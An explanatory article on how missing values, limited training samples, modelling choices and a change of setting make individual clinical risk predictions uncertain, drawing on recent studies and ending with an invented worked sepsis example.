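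Tsvetanova and colleagues used simulation to measure how much missing values worsen predictions. They created 200,000 artificial patients at a time, half for developing a model and half for testing it, with two predictors and a 20% chance of the outcome. They removed one predictor's value from 10%, 20% or 50% of the patients, selecting them in ways that ranged from pure chance to dependence on the patient's own outcome. Because they had written the true formula, they could measure how far each combination of methods fell short of it across 600 scenarios.

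If staff will use the model only when the record is complete, the developers should fill gaps in their research data by multiple imputation, using the outcome as one of the variables that predict the missing values. The outcome helps to recover those values, and using it does no harm because nobody will need to impute anything at the bedside. If the model will accept gaps, the developers should handle them the same way at every stage, with a method that doesn't depend on the outcome, which isn't known when the prediction is made. The study recommends either filling each gap with a single estimate based on the patient's other values or using pattern submodels, because developers can publish either without releasing their patients' data.

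QRISK handles missing values differently in development and in use. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a model applied to complete records, but the calculator replaces missing values with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that a tool used on both complete and incomplete records would ideally contain two models.

Their most useful finding for a hospital about to buy a model is that the error in measured performance depended mainly on how the testers filled in missing values, and much less on how the developers had. Testers who use multiple imputation are estimating how well the model would perform if no data were missing. If the hospital's software will insert averages, the test should too, even if the developers used a better method.

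The simulation had only two predictors and very large samples. The researchers also analysed 6,600 real patients who had part of a lung removed, 204 of whom died within 90 days. In this data, multiple imputation and single estimates gave similar results, while averages and pattern submodels again had to be tested the way they would be used. No variable in the data they received was missing for more than 20% of patients, which probably made the differences look smaller.

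Gaps in the training data also increase estimation uncertainty. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated models with ten predictors, using the smallest training samples allowed by current formulas, which assume complete records. When values were missing, the models' predictions were often more extreme than the formulas are meant to allow, and in some scenarios developers would have needed twice as many patients to compensate.

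### Measuring the doubt that remains

None of these methods, however well matched, shows the doctor how much a missing value could matter for this patient. Filling in a single value gives a single risk, so the software has to try many values to measure the uncertainty.

The first step is to draw a plausible value for each gap, given everything in the record. A common technique is multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which estimates each missing value in turn from all the others and adds random variation to reflect the estimate's uncertainty. If two values are missing, the draws have to preserve the correlation between them. Low blood pressure and raised lactate tend to occur together, so drawing them independently would produce too many patients with one and not the other.

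The software then runs the model on each completed record. A hundred draws for the man would contain about 75 normal lactates and 25 raised ones, giving about 75 risks of 10% and 25 of 50%. The spread of these risks is the patient-data uncertainty. The model's weights are the same in every run, so the spread does not show whether the model is right.

Finally, the software compares the risks with the decision threshold of 15%. The man's two risks are on either side of it, so the blood test could change his treatment. Another man's risk might be 2% if his lactate is normal and 9% if it is raised. Although the result could more than quadruple his risk, he would stay below the threshold either way, so his missing value doesn't matter for the decision about sepsis treatment.

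Agreement among the draws is strong evidence, but not proof, that the missing value wouldn't move the patient across the threshold. If the value has a 1% chance of doing so, 100 draws will miss that possibility more than a third of the time. At 3%, they will miss it about one time in 20. A hospital might reasonably want more draws when the condition is fatal and the test is cheap.

The draws also depend on an assumption, normally that patients without a result resemble tested patients whose other values are the same. When staff chose not to test because the patient looked well, the draws will be too pessimistic, and taking more of them will not correct this.

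### How many predictors a decision needs

*A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (July 2026) applies this procedure under the name Feature Sufficiency Analysis. A patient's available values count as sufficient if 100 draws of the missing values all give risks on the same side of the threshold. The method works with any model because it only requires running the model repeatedly.

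The researchers tried it on two models. The first used 12 predictors to estimate which of 9,238 heart-surgery patients at a hospital in Maine would need a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The second used 35 predictors to estimate ten-year mortality among 13,442 outpatients from a US national survey of the early 1970s. For each model, they kept a fifth of the patients for testing and hid all their values. They then revealed the values one at a time, starting with the most important predictor, and noted when each patient's revealed values became sufficient.

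For 86% of the heart-surgery patients and 91% of the outpatients, at most half the predictors were enough to reach the full model's decision. When the researchers revealed the heart-surgery values in order of cost, about three-quarters of these patients reached the decision without an ultrasound scan of the heart, one of the slower and more expensive tests. A few values are enough for most patients because their risk is far from the threshold. Only about 10% of the heart-surgery patients needed prolonged ventilation, so for many, the first few predictors indicated a risk so low that the remaining values could not have changed the decision.

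Hospitals should expect lower figures in practice. The researchers acknowledge that revealing the most important predictor first is idealised, and that patients would need more values on average if results arrived in the order they do in ordinary work. The outpatient data are also unusual because about 75% of the people in them had died, far more than one would expect in ten years at an ordinary clinic.

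"Sufficient" means only that the remaining values would not change the model's decision, which may still be wrong. Among the heart-surgery patients for whom at most half the predictors were sufficient, the model missed 31% of those who went on to need prolonged ventilation. These missed patients would all have counted as not needing further tests.

The researchers checked whether the draws were realistic by hiding known values and comparing them with what the software drew, and the two matched closely. But values hidden at random are missing completely at random, so this check cannot show how well the method works when staff had a reason not to test. The team had also filled gaps in the original data with averages before building the models, so some of the "complete" records contained estimates. The models therefore learned from data with gaps filled by averages, while the analysis used MICE,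 the kind of mismatch Tsvetanova and colleagues warn about.

A missing value matters most for the remaining patients, who needed more than half the predictors. The researchers call them "hard to predict". Even with every value present, the outpatient model's AUC among its 233 hard patients was 0.46, no better than chance. This is partly because of how the group was chosen. Patients are hard to predict when their risks lie close to the threshold, and a model can't easily rank people with nearly the same risk. Of the hard patients above the threshold of about 70%, 72% died, compared with about 80% of those below it. Both figures are roughly what one would expect if everyone's risk was near 70%.

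Collecting all 35 values for these 233 people would have removed their patient-data uncertainty, but the resulting decisions would have been right only 54% of the time. Predictions for the hard patients in the heart-surgery group were better, with an AUC of 0.79, so further tests were more worthwhile for them.

Another of the researchers' comparisons bears directly on the difference between the man and the woman at 20%. They measured each patient's estimation uncertainty and found that the patients with the most overlapped little with the hard group. Uncertainty from missing values and uncertainty from a limited training sample largely affected different people, so a tool that flagged only one kind would overlook many patients with the other.

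### A formula in place of random draws

Running a model 100 times for every patient is awkward in a hospital record system that already struggles with simple imputation. If the model is logistic, arithmetic can do the same job. The risk depends on L, the weighted sum of the patient's values. Each missing value has a best estimate and a variance, which measures how far the true value might be from that estimate. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the variances add up:

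Var(L) = b₁²v₁ + b₂²v₂ + …

Here v is the variance of each value, which is 0 if the value was measured, and b is its weight. A 90% interval for L extends 1.645 times the square root of Var(L) on either side of the best estimate, and the logistic formula converts its two ends into risks.

Suppose L is −2, a risk of about 12%, and two values are missing, each with a variance of 1. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.3, so they add 0.64 and 0.09 to the variance. The interval runs from about 3% to 36%. Measuring the first value would narrow it to roughly 8% to 18% if the result were close to the estimate, but measuring the second would hardly narrow it. Because the weights are squared, one important missing value usually adds more uncertainty than several minor ones, so a warning that only counts missing values can mislead.

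In November 2026, Lai and colleagues developed a fuller version of this formula that also accounts for the indirect effects of one predictor through another. They compared its 90% intervals with those from 100,000 random draws. With up to 60% of the predictors missing, the average error in interval width was at most 2.3%, and the calculation took 1 to 3 milliseconds per patient.

The researchers simulated the missing values in this test by deleting them from more complete records, either at random or in a way that depended on body mass index. The 2.3% therefore shows that the formula is a good substitute for random draws that make the same assumptions, but not that the intervals would contain the right risks for patients whose doctors had chosen not to test them.

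The formula is also less useful when one yes-or-no value dominates. Random draws show that the man's risk is either 10% or 50%, whereas an interval of 10% to 50% would suggest that it could also be 30%.

Lai and colleagues used their measure to choose which records a person should review. They ranked patients by the uncertainty in L that came from missing values and set aside the most uncertain 30%. Among the remaining patients, the AUC rose by 0.013 in a lung-screening trial, a very small gain, and by 0.061 in a study of adults from four ethnic groups. These results don't show whether a doctor's review would improve the predictions for the patients set aside.

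They had good reason to rank by the uncertainty in L rather than by the width of the interval in percentage points, because the width depends on the risk as well as on the missing data. With the same two values missing, the interval would be about five times as wide for a patient at 50% as for a patient at 5%. Ranking by width would fill the top of the list with patients near 50%, including some with complete records.

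### Choosing the next test

Once the software finds that a missing value could change the decision, it can suggest which test to do. If there is only one possible test, the threshold rule is enough. Lai and colleagues used this rule to reduce the number of CT scans that a radiologist had to read.

The rule beat a standard calculator, but this result deserves some caution because the lung-screening trial had not measured blood pressure, cholesterol or kidney function. The researchers instead gave the calculator the same reference values for everybody. In the other study, staff had measured these things. For decisions about statins in 1,465 people, the researchers' method and the guideline's way of choosing whom to scan gave almost identical benefit for the same number of scans.

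To choose among several tests, the software can simulate plausible results for each one, estimate how much better the decision would be on average, and subtract the burden of the test. The lactate test saves the equivalent of 25 unnecessary treatments for every 100 men like the one without a result, so it is worth ordering if the blood sample and the wait are less than a quarter as bad for each man as an unnecessary treatment. The software then adds the new result to the record and repeats the comparison, stopping when no test's expected benefit exceeds its burden.

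Choosing the best single test at each step is simple, but it can miss a pair of tests that are decisive together and uninformative separately. Researchers have tried to solve this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which sequences of choices work best. Feature Sufficiency Analysis leaves the choice of the next test to future work.

Any such rule, called an acquisition policy, is hard to evaluate before a hospital adopts it. Past records contain only the results of tests that doctors ordered, so they cannot directly show what would have happened under a different policy. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) scores a policy by how predictable the outcome is once the policy has finished ordering tests, minus the cost of the tests. Its example is Alzheimer's disease, where most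 patients have memory tests and blood tests but only a few, mainly those at high risk, have a spinal fluid sample.

The researchers estimate the score for a policy that would order spinal fluid tests more widely by giving extra weight to the patients who had one. If doctors tested one in ten patients of a certain age and memory score, each tested patient counts ten times, representing themselves and nine untested patients. This works only if doctors ordered the test at least occasionally for every kind of patient the policy would test, and if their decisions depended only on information recorded for everybody. If doctors relied on an impression that they never wrote down, the tested patients won't represent the untested ones well, and the policy's estimated score will be wrong.

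Kobayashi and colleagues identify a further bias, against tests that doctors seldom order. After a rare test, a patient's outcome looks hard to predict partly because of chance and partly because few past patients had the test, which makes the estimate itself uncertain. A score that adds the two together will make the spinal fluid test look less informative than it is. The researchers prove that the resulting error equals the uncertainty in the estimate, called the epistemic part, and remove it by scoring only the part due to chance. In their experiments on artificial and real data, this consistently brought the estimated scores closer to the true ones.

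The correction is right for judging how much a test could reveal, but a doctor who orders the test tomorrow will have to use the model as it is today. The spinal fluid test fills a gap in the patient's record but puts the patient in a small group for which the model had little training data. The test therefore replaces some patient-data uncertainty with estimation uncertainty, which further tests on that patient cannot reduce.

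## Finding out how far the model itself may be wrong

Developers can measure estimation uncertainty, one of the three parts of model uncertainty, with the records they already have. The other two are harder. Someone has to build alternative models to measure modelling-choice uncertainty, and test the model on patients from elsewhere to measure applicability uncertainty. A hospital that buys a tool usually receives one formula, with no record of how much its predictions might have varied.

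### Rebuilding the model from resampled patients

The direct way would be to recruit hundreds of training samples and build a model from each, which nobody can afford. The bootstrap imitates this with the one sample the developers have:

1. Take the training data, say 500 patients, and draw 500 records at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients come up several times, and a little over a third don't come up at all.
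2. Build a new model from the drawn records, repeating every step of the original development.
3. Enter the patient's values into the new model and note the risk.
4. Repeat the first three steps at least 200 times, and preferably 1,000.
5. Sort the risks and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% uncertainty interval.

If the developers picked eight predictors out of thirty, another sample might have led them to pick different ones. A bootstrap that keeps the same eight in the second step every time will give intervals that are too narrow.

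Riley and colleagues used records from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, to show how much the size of the training sample matters. They built one logistic model of death within 30 days from all 40,830 patients, 2,851 of whom died, and another in the same way from a random 500 of these patients, 35 of whom died. They ran 10,000 bootstrap repeats for each model. The model built from 500 patients gave one person a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. The lower end is close to the 7% average for the whole trial, while at the upper end the patient is more likely to die than to survive. The full dataset gave much narrower intervals for the same people.

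The bootstrap treats the training records as if they were the whole population. If those records include nobody with the woman's combination of illnesses, redrawing them will not add such a patient. Every repeat will then extrapolate from the same other people, so her interval may be too narrow.

A hospital can't run the bootstrap itself without the training data, so the developers would have to supply the repeat models along with the main one. Riley and colleagues hope this will become common practice.

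### Working from the weights

For an ordinary logistic model there is a shortcut. The software that finds the weights also estimates how uncertain each one is and how the errors in any two of them go together. It stores these figures in a table, the variance-covariance matrix. The formula for missing values in the previous section took the weights as known and the patient's values as uncertain. Here the values are known and the weights are uncertain. With one predictor, the variance of L is:

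Var(L) = Var(b₀) + x₁²Var(b₁) + 2x₁Cov(b₀, b₁)

Cov is the covariance. It is negative in the example below because a sample that makes b₀ too high tends to make b₁ too low. Models with more predictors have a covariance term for every pair of weights.

Suppose the only predictor is whether the patient has a rare illness. The outcome occurred in 100 of the 1,000 training patients without the illness and 5 of the 25 with it, so the model gives risks of 10% and 20%. For someone without the illness, x₁ is 0 and only the first term, 0.011, remains. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of 0.011 on either side of L, which gives risks from about 8% to 12%. For someone with the illness, the three terms are 0.011, 0.261 and −0.022, which add up to 0.25, and the interval runs from 9% to 40%. Both predictions come from the same model and complete records, but the second is less certain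 because only 25 training patients had the illness.

This calculation takes no noticeable time at the bedside. But it assumes a reasonably large sample and a fixed list of predictors, so it misses the uncertainty that comes from choosing the predictors.

Developers can also use the matrix before they collect any data. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a part that depends on the mix of patients and the expected model, and a part that is one divided by the number of patients. Quadrupling the number of patients therefore halves the width of every interval for L. In one example, a model of acute kidney injury with nine predictors, the usual formulas, which aim for good average performance, give a minimum of 511 patients. With 795, the expected 95% intervals would still be 17 percentage points wide on average, with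 averages of 13 points for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. If developers kept recruiting in the same proportions, they would need very roughly seven times as many patients to make Asian patients' intervals as narrow as White patients' are with 795. Recruiting a higher proportion of Asian patients would take fewer additional patients.

A Bayesian analysis produces an interval differently. The developers first choose a prior distribution, which describes the plausible values of each weight. A common choice is centred on zero, so that a predictor gets a large weight only if the data support it strongly. Software combines the prior with the training data to produce a posterior distribution, which describes the sets of weights that remain plausible. It then draws, say, 1,000 sets of weights from the posterior, calculates the patient's risk with each, and keeps the middle 95% of the results.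 If the model and the prior are right, there is a 95% probability that the patient's risk lies in this interval. People often interpret the other kinds of interval this way too, although strictly that is incorrect.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, simulated developing a model to predict complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. For each method, they built 1,000 models from different samples and compared the risks the models gave each woman. With samples of 75 women, the middle 95% of a woman's risks spanned 66 percentage points on average under ordinary logistic regression. A Bayesian version with priors centred on zero reduced this to 48 points, but 75 women were still too few.

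Riley and colleagues' earlier article cites a Bayesian model by Fanconi and colleagues, which predicts whether cancer patients will need urgent care after starting chemotherapy. Fanconi's group identified patients whose intervals crossed the 20% threshold and suggested getting more information before classifying them. If a patient's record is complete, that information has to come from outside the model. The model's risk estimates were also more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

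### When averaging changes the decision

A model's formula gives the risk for the best-fitting set of weights. Riley and colleagues argue that doctors should instead use the average risk over all the plausible sets. They describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. He would have the biopsy based on the fitted formula, which gives him a risk of 0.051, but not based on the mean of his bootstrap distribution, which is 0.047.

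Averaging is right in principle, because the expected benefit of a decision depends on the average risk across everything that might be true. But the case for averaging is clearer with a Bayesian posterior than with a bootstrap. The median of this man's bootstrap distribution was 0.043, so more than half of the repeat models gave him a lower risk than the original model's 0.051. This may mean the method tends to underestimate risk for men like him, in which case 0.051 is itself too low and averaging moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

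The answer matters little for this man because his threshold of 0.05 implies that he considers biopsy and no biopsy about equally good at that risk. Neither choice can be much worse than the other at 0.047 or 0.051. The spread of his distribution is a better guide to whether he should look for more evidence before deciding. The article also gives the example of a risk of 0.005 with an interval of 0.001 to 0.10. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might well choose no further tests, while a healthy 40-year-old might ask for another.

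### How many patients like this one

An interval is hard to explain to someone who has never met one. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, convert it into a number of patients. Suppose doctors had simply watched n people just like this patient and counted how many had the outcome. If the proportion was p, its variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective sample size is the n that would make this variance equal to the variance of the model's prediction:

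effective sample size = p(1 − p) / Var(predicted risk)

For a logistic model, the effective sample size is approximately 1 / [Var(L) × p(1 − p)]. In the example of the rare illness, it is 1 / (0.25 × 0.16) = 25, exactly the number of training patients who had the illness. The formula gives about 80 for the 54-year-old in the CRASH example, although that model was trained on some 10,000 patients. For the heart-attack patient with a risk of 0.24, it gives about 11 out of 500.

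Thomassen and colleagues tried effective sample size as a measure on 1,214 of the GUSTO-I patients, 28 of whom arrived in shock. In a logistic model with age and shock as predictors, patients in shock had effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. Telling such a patient that the prediction comes from a study of 1,214 people would be true but misleading.

The effective sample size can mislead because it isn't a count of actual patients. Some of the youngest patients had effective sample sizes above 1,214, the number of patients in the data, because the formula's result grows without limit as the predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%. The calculation also assumes that the model is correct. When the researchers left shock out of the model, the effective sample size for patients in shock rose sharply because the model now treated everyone of a similar age as similar to them. Their predictions became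 more precise but less appropriate. A large effective sample size therefore shows that the data include many patients the model treats as similar, and a doctor still has to judge whether they really are.

The 2023 formula works only for regression models. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to machine learning by estimating the variance of each prediction with a bootstrap. They trained five kinds of model on 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I, using the same 15 candidate predictors, and tested how well the models ranked patients from other countries.

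| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest to highest | AUC in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 | 0.83 |
| Elastic net (regression with shrunken weights) | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees added together) | 353 | 3 to 2,595 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 to 942 | 0.82 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 4 | 1 to 1,643 | 0.82 |

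A buyer comparing only the last column would have no reason to prefer any of them. Yet for a patient with a 7% risk, the prediction would typically vary between training samples by half a percentage point with an effective sample size of 2,532, and by 13 points with an effective sample size of 4.

The random forest probably did worse than it could have, because the researchers tuned the other machine-learning models but left it on the software's default settings to save computing time. In simulations where they knew the right answer, the ordinary bootstrap greatly understated the variance of random forests and overstated it for neural networks. A different version did better for all five models. It keeps the training patients' predictors, uses the fitted model to simulate new outcomes for them, and refits the model to those outcomes. A developer who reports a stability check on a random forest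 should therefore say which bootstrap they used.

Effective sample sizes were also low in *Machine learning quantifies immuno-virological interactions* (2026), which presents a model that predicts whether a new drug combination will work for people whose HIV treatment has failed. The median was 3.9, and 60.8% of patients were below 5.

Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a tool might withhold any prediction with an effective sample size below 10, which would leave most patients without a prediction from this HIV model. Even that cut-off is low, since an effective sample size of 10 gives an interval from about 5% to 54% at a predicted risk of 20%. Ewout Steyerberg, one of the group, still listed the cut-off as a question for research in a talk in May 2026.

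### The same data, a different model

Some of the variation comes from randomness in training. Neural networks start from random weights and process the training records in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times on simulated patients. With 500 training patients, the larger neural network's predictions for one person with a true risk between 40% and 50% spanned about 14 percentage points when only the random start changed. They spanned 49 points when the training patients changed as well. For standard logistic regression, the figures were 0 and 26.

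The paper's abstract describes the effects of changing the training patients and changing the random start as comparable in size. In these figures, the random start produced a range about a quarter as wide, but its 14 points could still move a patient across a threshold for no medical reason. Developers can reduce the variation from the random start by averaging the predictions of many training runs. Enlarging the training set to 5,000 patients reduced the range from changing patients to 15 points for the network and 8 for logistic regression.

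Choosing a different algorithm can change an individual's estimated risk, even with a large sample. In *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) trained six algorithms on the same 5,909 women with ovarian tumours, using the same nine predictors, then applied them to 3,199 other women. Four of the six had an AUC of 0.92 for telling benign from malignant tumours, and the others had 0.90 and 0.89. For 29% of the women, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance that the tumour was benign differed by at least 20 percentage points.

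Part of that disagreement came from the support vector machine, which was badly calibrated. This algorithm separates groups with a boundary and was not designed to produce probabilities. XGBoost and the neural network placed 3% of women on opposite sides of the 10% threshold, the smallest share for any pair of models. The largest share, 30%, was for a pair that included the support vector machine. Checking calibration would have ruled out that model and left a smaller disagreement that no group-level check could resolve.

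Results vary as much between analysts as between algorithms. In *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, the slides of that May talk, Steyerberg (2026) describes a project in which 29 teams of analysts used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

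### The experiment with 59,400 models

Barreñada and colleagues varied the sample, the modelling choices and the setting together. They started from a sensible model, a logistic regression that used six predictors to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They varied the modelling in 33 ways, 27 using regression and six using decision trees. They varied the data handling in six ways, by measuring tumour size as a diameter or a volume and filling in missing CA125 values by one of three methods. The training patients came from Leuven, Malmö or Rome, where 37%, 23% and 50% of the tumours were malignant. Together these choices gave 594 scenarios. At each of three sample sizes (400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients), they trained every scenario on 100 random samples, making 59,400 models per size. Since no hospital had 10,000 patients, they drew the samples from artificial records that imitated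 the real ones.

Every model then estimated the risk for each of the same 100 real patients from Leuven. The table shows the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's estimated risks, averaged over the 100 patients. It also shows the average share of models whose estimate fell on the opposite side of the 10% surgery threshold from the majority.

| Training patients | Range when only the sample varied | Models against the majority | Range when everything varied | Models against the majority |
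|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 6% | 46 points | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 2% | 41 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 1% | 39 points | 11% |

The confidence interval for the main model at 10,000 patients would be about 4 points wide and would capture a tenth of the variation the researchers found. The mean AUC hardly changed, at 0.92 or 0.93 in every row.

No single choice accounts for the 39 points. At 10,000 patients, changing only the modelling produced an average range of 18 points, or 11 among the regression versions. For logistic regression, changing only the data handling gave 9 points, changing only the hospital gave 11, and changing only the sample gave 4. Random forests trained on 10,000 patients still varied by 17 points from one sample to another, so a large dataset makes even this variation small only for simpler models.

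The 39 points are not an uncertainty interval, because nobody assigned probabilities to the scenarios. For a woman in Leuven, a model trained in Leuven is more plausible than one trained in Rome, but the calculation counts them equally. Some versions also use methods that a careful developer would avoid, such as splitting age at the median. One method filled in missing CA125 results with the typical value for patients with the same outcome, which nobody knows before surgery. If the researchers also did this for the 26 test patients without a CA125 result, the inputs to those models contained information about the outcome. That might explain why versions that differed only in data handling reached AUCs of up to 0.98, while no version that differed only in its sample exceeded 0.95.

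Other features of the experiment lower the figure. Every model used the same six predictors, although choosing predictors is one of the biggest decisions developers make. The old records also limited how far the researchers could vary the measurements. They think they underestimated the total. The exact figure matters less than how little it fell as the training data grew. Steyerberg concludes in his slides that measuring all of a model's uncertainty is impossible, because there are too many models someone might reasonably have built.

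### What patients at a new hospital can show

A hospital can't repeat that experiment, but it can check its model on its own past patients whose outcomes are known. Staff run the model on these patients and draw a calibration curve, which plots the observed proportion of outcomes against the predicted risk. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. They add a confidence band, which is narrow at risk levels where the hospital has many patients and wide where it has few.

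Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of breast cancer returning within five years. Among women given a predicted risk of 0.8, the band for the observed proportion ran from 0.78 to 1.00. Among those given 0.2, it ran from about 0.25 to 0.45. The second band lies entirely above the prediction, so the model probably underestimated the risk for those women in that setting, which is direct evidence of applicability uncertainty. A doctor there could tell a woman with a predicted risk of 20% that, of 100 women given the same figure, probably about 25 to 45 would have a recurrence. The curve doesn't show whether the mismatch comes from different patients, predictors that work differently there, or chance.

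The calibration curve averages over everyone who received the same predicted risk. Suppose that half the sepsis patients given 20% at a new hospital have a real risk of 10%, and the other half have a real risk of 30%. The curve would pass through 20%, so the model would look accurate. With a treatment threshold of 15%, the hospital would treat the first half unnecessarily. Adding more patients would narrow the confidence band around the 20% and make the model look even better.

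Steyerberg ranks calibration in four levels. At the first, the average predicted risk is right. At the second, the risks are also neither too extreme nor too modest overall. At the third, the observed proportion matches at each predicted risk, which is what the curve checks. At the fourth, which he calls "utopia", it matches for every combination of predictor values. Hospitals can get slightly closer to the fourth level by drawing separate curves for groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity, but each group has fewer patients, so its curve has a wider band. Separate curves would not help the woman with the rare illnesses. If 1 patient in 10,000 resembles her, a check on 20,000 patients would include about two like her.

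The bootstrap interval uses her own predictor values but assumes that she comes from the developers' population. The calibration band uses data from her own hospital but groups her with everyone else whose predicted risk is 20%. A tool that reports only one of them as "the uncertainty" of her risk therefore omits uncertainty that the other would include, and neither accounts for the other models that someone might have built.

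### Can an unstable model still help patients?

Barreñada and colleagues argue that using a model is justified if decisions based on it lead to better results across a population, even though another model with the same overall benefit would treat some individuals differently. They therefore see no need to be sceptical of a model just because competent developers could have given the same patient a very different risk.

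This can be true because most disagreement between models either leaves a patient on the same side of the threshold or occurs close to it, where a wrong decision does little harm. In the GUSTO-I data, Miller and Blume found that neural networks disagreed most about high-risk patients, whose predicted risks were well above the 7% threshold at which the decision would change.

The usual measure of overall benefit is net benefit, the proportion of all patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for those it selects wrongly. The risk threshold for selecting patients sets the size of the penalty. In Ledger and colleagues' ovarian study, all six algorithms had a net benefit of 0.33 or 0.34 at the 10% threshold, compared with 0.31 for referring everyone. The gain was small because referring everyone was already a good policy.

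The 59,400-model experiment gives it weaker support than one would expect. Relative utility is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than the best simple rule, which here is operating on everyone. With 10,000 training patients, the median relative utility was 0.18 and the range was −1.5 to 0.84. At −1.5, a model must have missed at least nine of the 49 cancers in the test group, so some of the models would have harmed this population even though the median was positive. The test group is also too small to settle the matter. With 51 benign tumours and a 10% threshold, one extra missed cancer lowers the relative utility by 0.18, enough to cancel the median benefit.

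Riley and colleagues' pre-eclampsia simulation is a better test because it evaluated every model on 100,000 simulated women. Ordinary logistic models trained on samples of 456 kept about 98% of the net benefit of a perfectly estimated model, even though the risks they gave an individual woman spanned 25 percentage points on average. The 98% overstates what the models contributed, because 68% of the women had complications and the threshold was 50%, so treating everyone as high-risk would keep 88%. The logistic models kept about five-sixths of the net benefit that a perfectly estimated model would add over treating everyone.

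The less stable methods did much worse. For a random forest with deep trees, an individual's predicted risks spanned 52 percentage points, and the models kept 91% of the net benefit, only slightly more than treating everyone as high-risk. For gradient boosting, the family that includes XGBoost, the risks spanned 88 points and the models kept 86% of the net benefit, so on average they were worse than having no model. Logistic regression with 75 women kept 88%, which was no better than having no model.

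The reply is right when instability is moderate and someone has measured the benefit in the population concerned. It fails when instability is severe, because a population's benefit comes only from decisions made for individuals. It can also hide differences between groups. In the kidney-injury example, the chance that the model would put a patient on the wrong side of the threshold averaged 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients. The hospital as a whole could have a positive net benefit while Asian patients benefited little or not at all.

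The reply also addresses whether a hospital should use a model, not how much weight a doctor should give the woman's 20%. Barreñada and colleagues accept this and urge great caution in discussing individual risks.

When two models perform equally well, Miller and Blume recommend the one whose individual predictions vary less. Steyerberg asks whether developers should give up some average performance for more certainty about individuals. But stability is useful only if the model also discriminates between higher-risk and lower-risk patients, since a model that gave everyone the average risk would be one of the most stable.

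## Separating the two for one patient: a worked example

The predictions for the man with no lactate result and the woman with the rare illnesses each involve only one kind of uncertainty. Most patients' predictions involve both, and their doctors need to know which is larger and how much would remain after a test. For a simple model, this can be calculated by hand. The example below uses an invented patient, Mr Hall, and an invented tool, with made-up weights and probabilities.

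### The model and the missing result

Mr Hall arrives in an emergency department with low blood pressure and a suspected infection. The department's sepsis tool is a logistic model with two predictors:

L = −4 + 1 × (low blood pressure) + 0.9 × lactate

L is the log-odds of sepsis, which the logistic formula converts into a risk. Low blood pressure is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and lactate is in millimoles per litre. Each extra unit of lactate multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 2.5. The department treats patients whose risk is 20% or more. The developers also supplied a standard error for L of 0.35, the typical size of the error due to their limited training sample. For simplicity, we use the same standard error for every patient, although in a real model it would be larger for unusual patients.

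Nobody has measured Mr Hall's lactate, so his log-odds are −3 + 0.9 × lactate. Suppose that, of patients whose records otherwise match his, 50% have a lactate of 1, 30% have 2 and 20% have 4. Real results can fall between these values, but the three are useful reference points. In *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a review of early sepsis care, De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues (2026) put the normal level at about 1.0 ± 0.5. They link a level of 2 or more to worse outcomes, and a level above 4 combined with low blood pressure to higher mortality.

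| Lactate | Probability | L | Risk of sepsis | Standard deviation of the risk from the model's error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.1 | 10.9% | 3.4 points | 5.8% to 19.6% |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 23.1% | 6.2 points | 13.2% to 37.4% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 8.0 points | 47.9% to 78.3% |

Each interval extends 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.686 on either side of L. Multiplying 0.35 by p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve at risk p, gives a close approximation of each standard deviation.

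Weighting the three risks by their probabilities gives Mr Hall's risk as things stand:

0.5 × 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.231 + 0.2 × 0.646 = 0.253

### Dividing the variance

The tool could have given Mr Hall a different risk because his lactate could have been any of three values, or because another training sample would have produced slightly different weights. Write R for the risk, x for what his record contains, and Z for his unknown lactate. A standard result, the law of total variance, divides the variance of R in two:

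Var(R | x) = Var(E[R | x, Z]) + E[Var(R | x, Z)]

The total variance of the risk is the sum of two parts. The variance between the risks for different lactate results is patient-data uncertainty, and the average variance that would remain once the result was known is estimation uncertainty, the only part of model uncertainty that the 0.35 covers. This formula leaves out chance because it divides the variance of the risk, whereas the earlier formula for the man at 20% divided the variance of the outcome, which includes chance.

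For the variance between results, take each risk's distance from the average, square it and weight it by its probability:

0.5 × (0.109 − 0.253)² + 0.3 × (0.231 − 0.253)² + 0.2 × (0.646 − 0.253)² ≈ 0.041

The square root of the variance is 0.20, so the missing lactate gives Mr Hall's risk a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the one-in-five chance that his lactate is 4.

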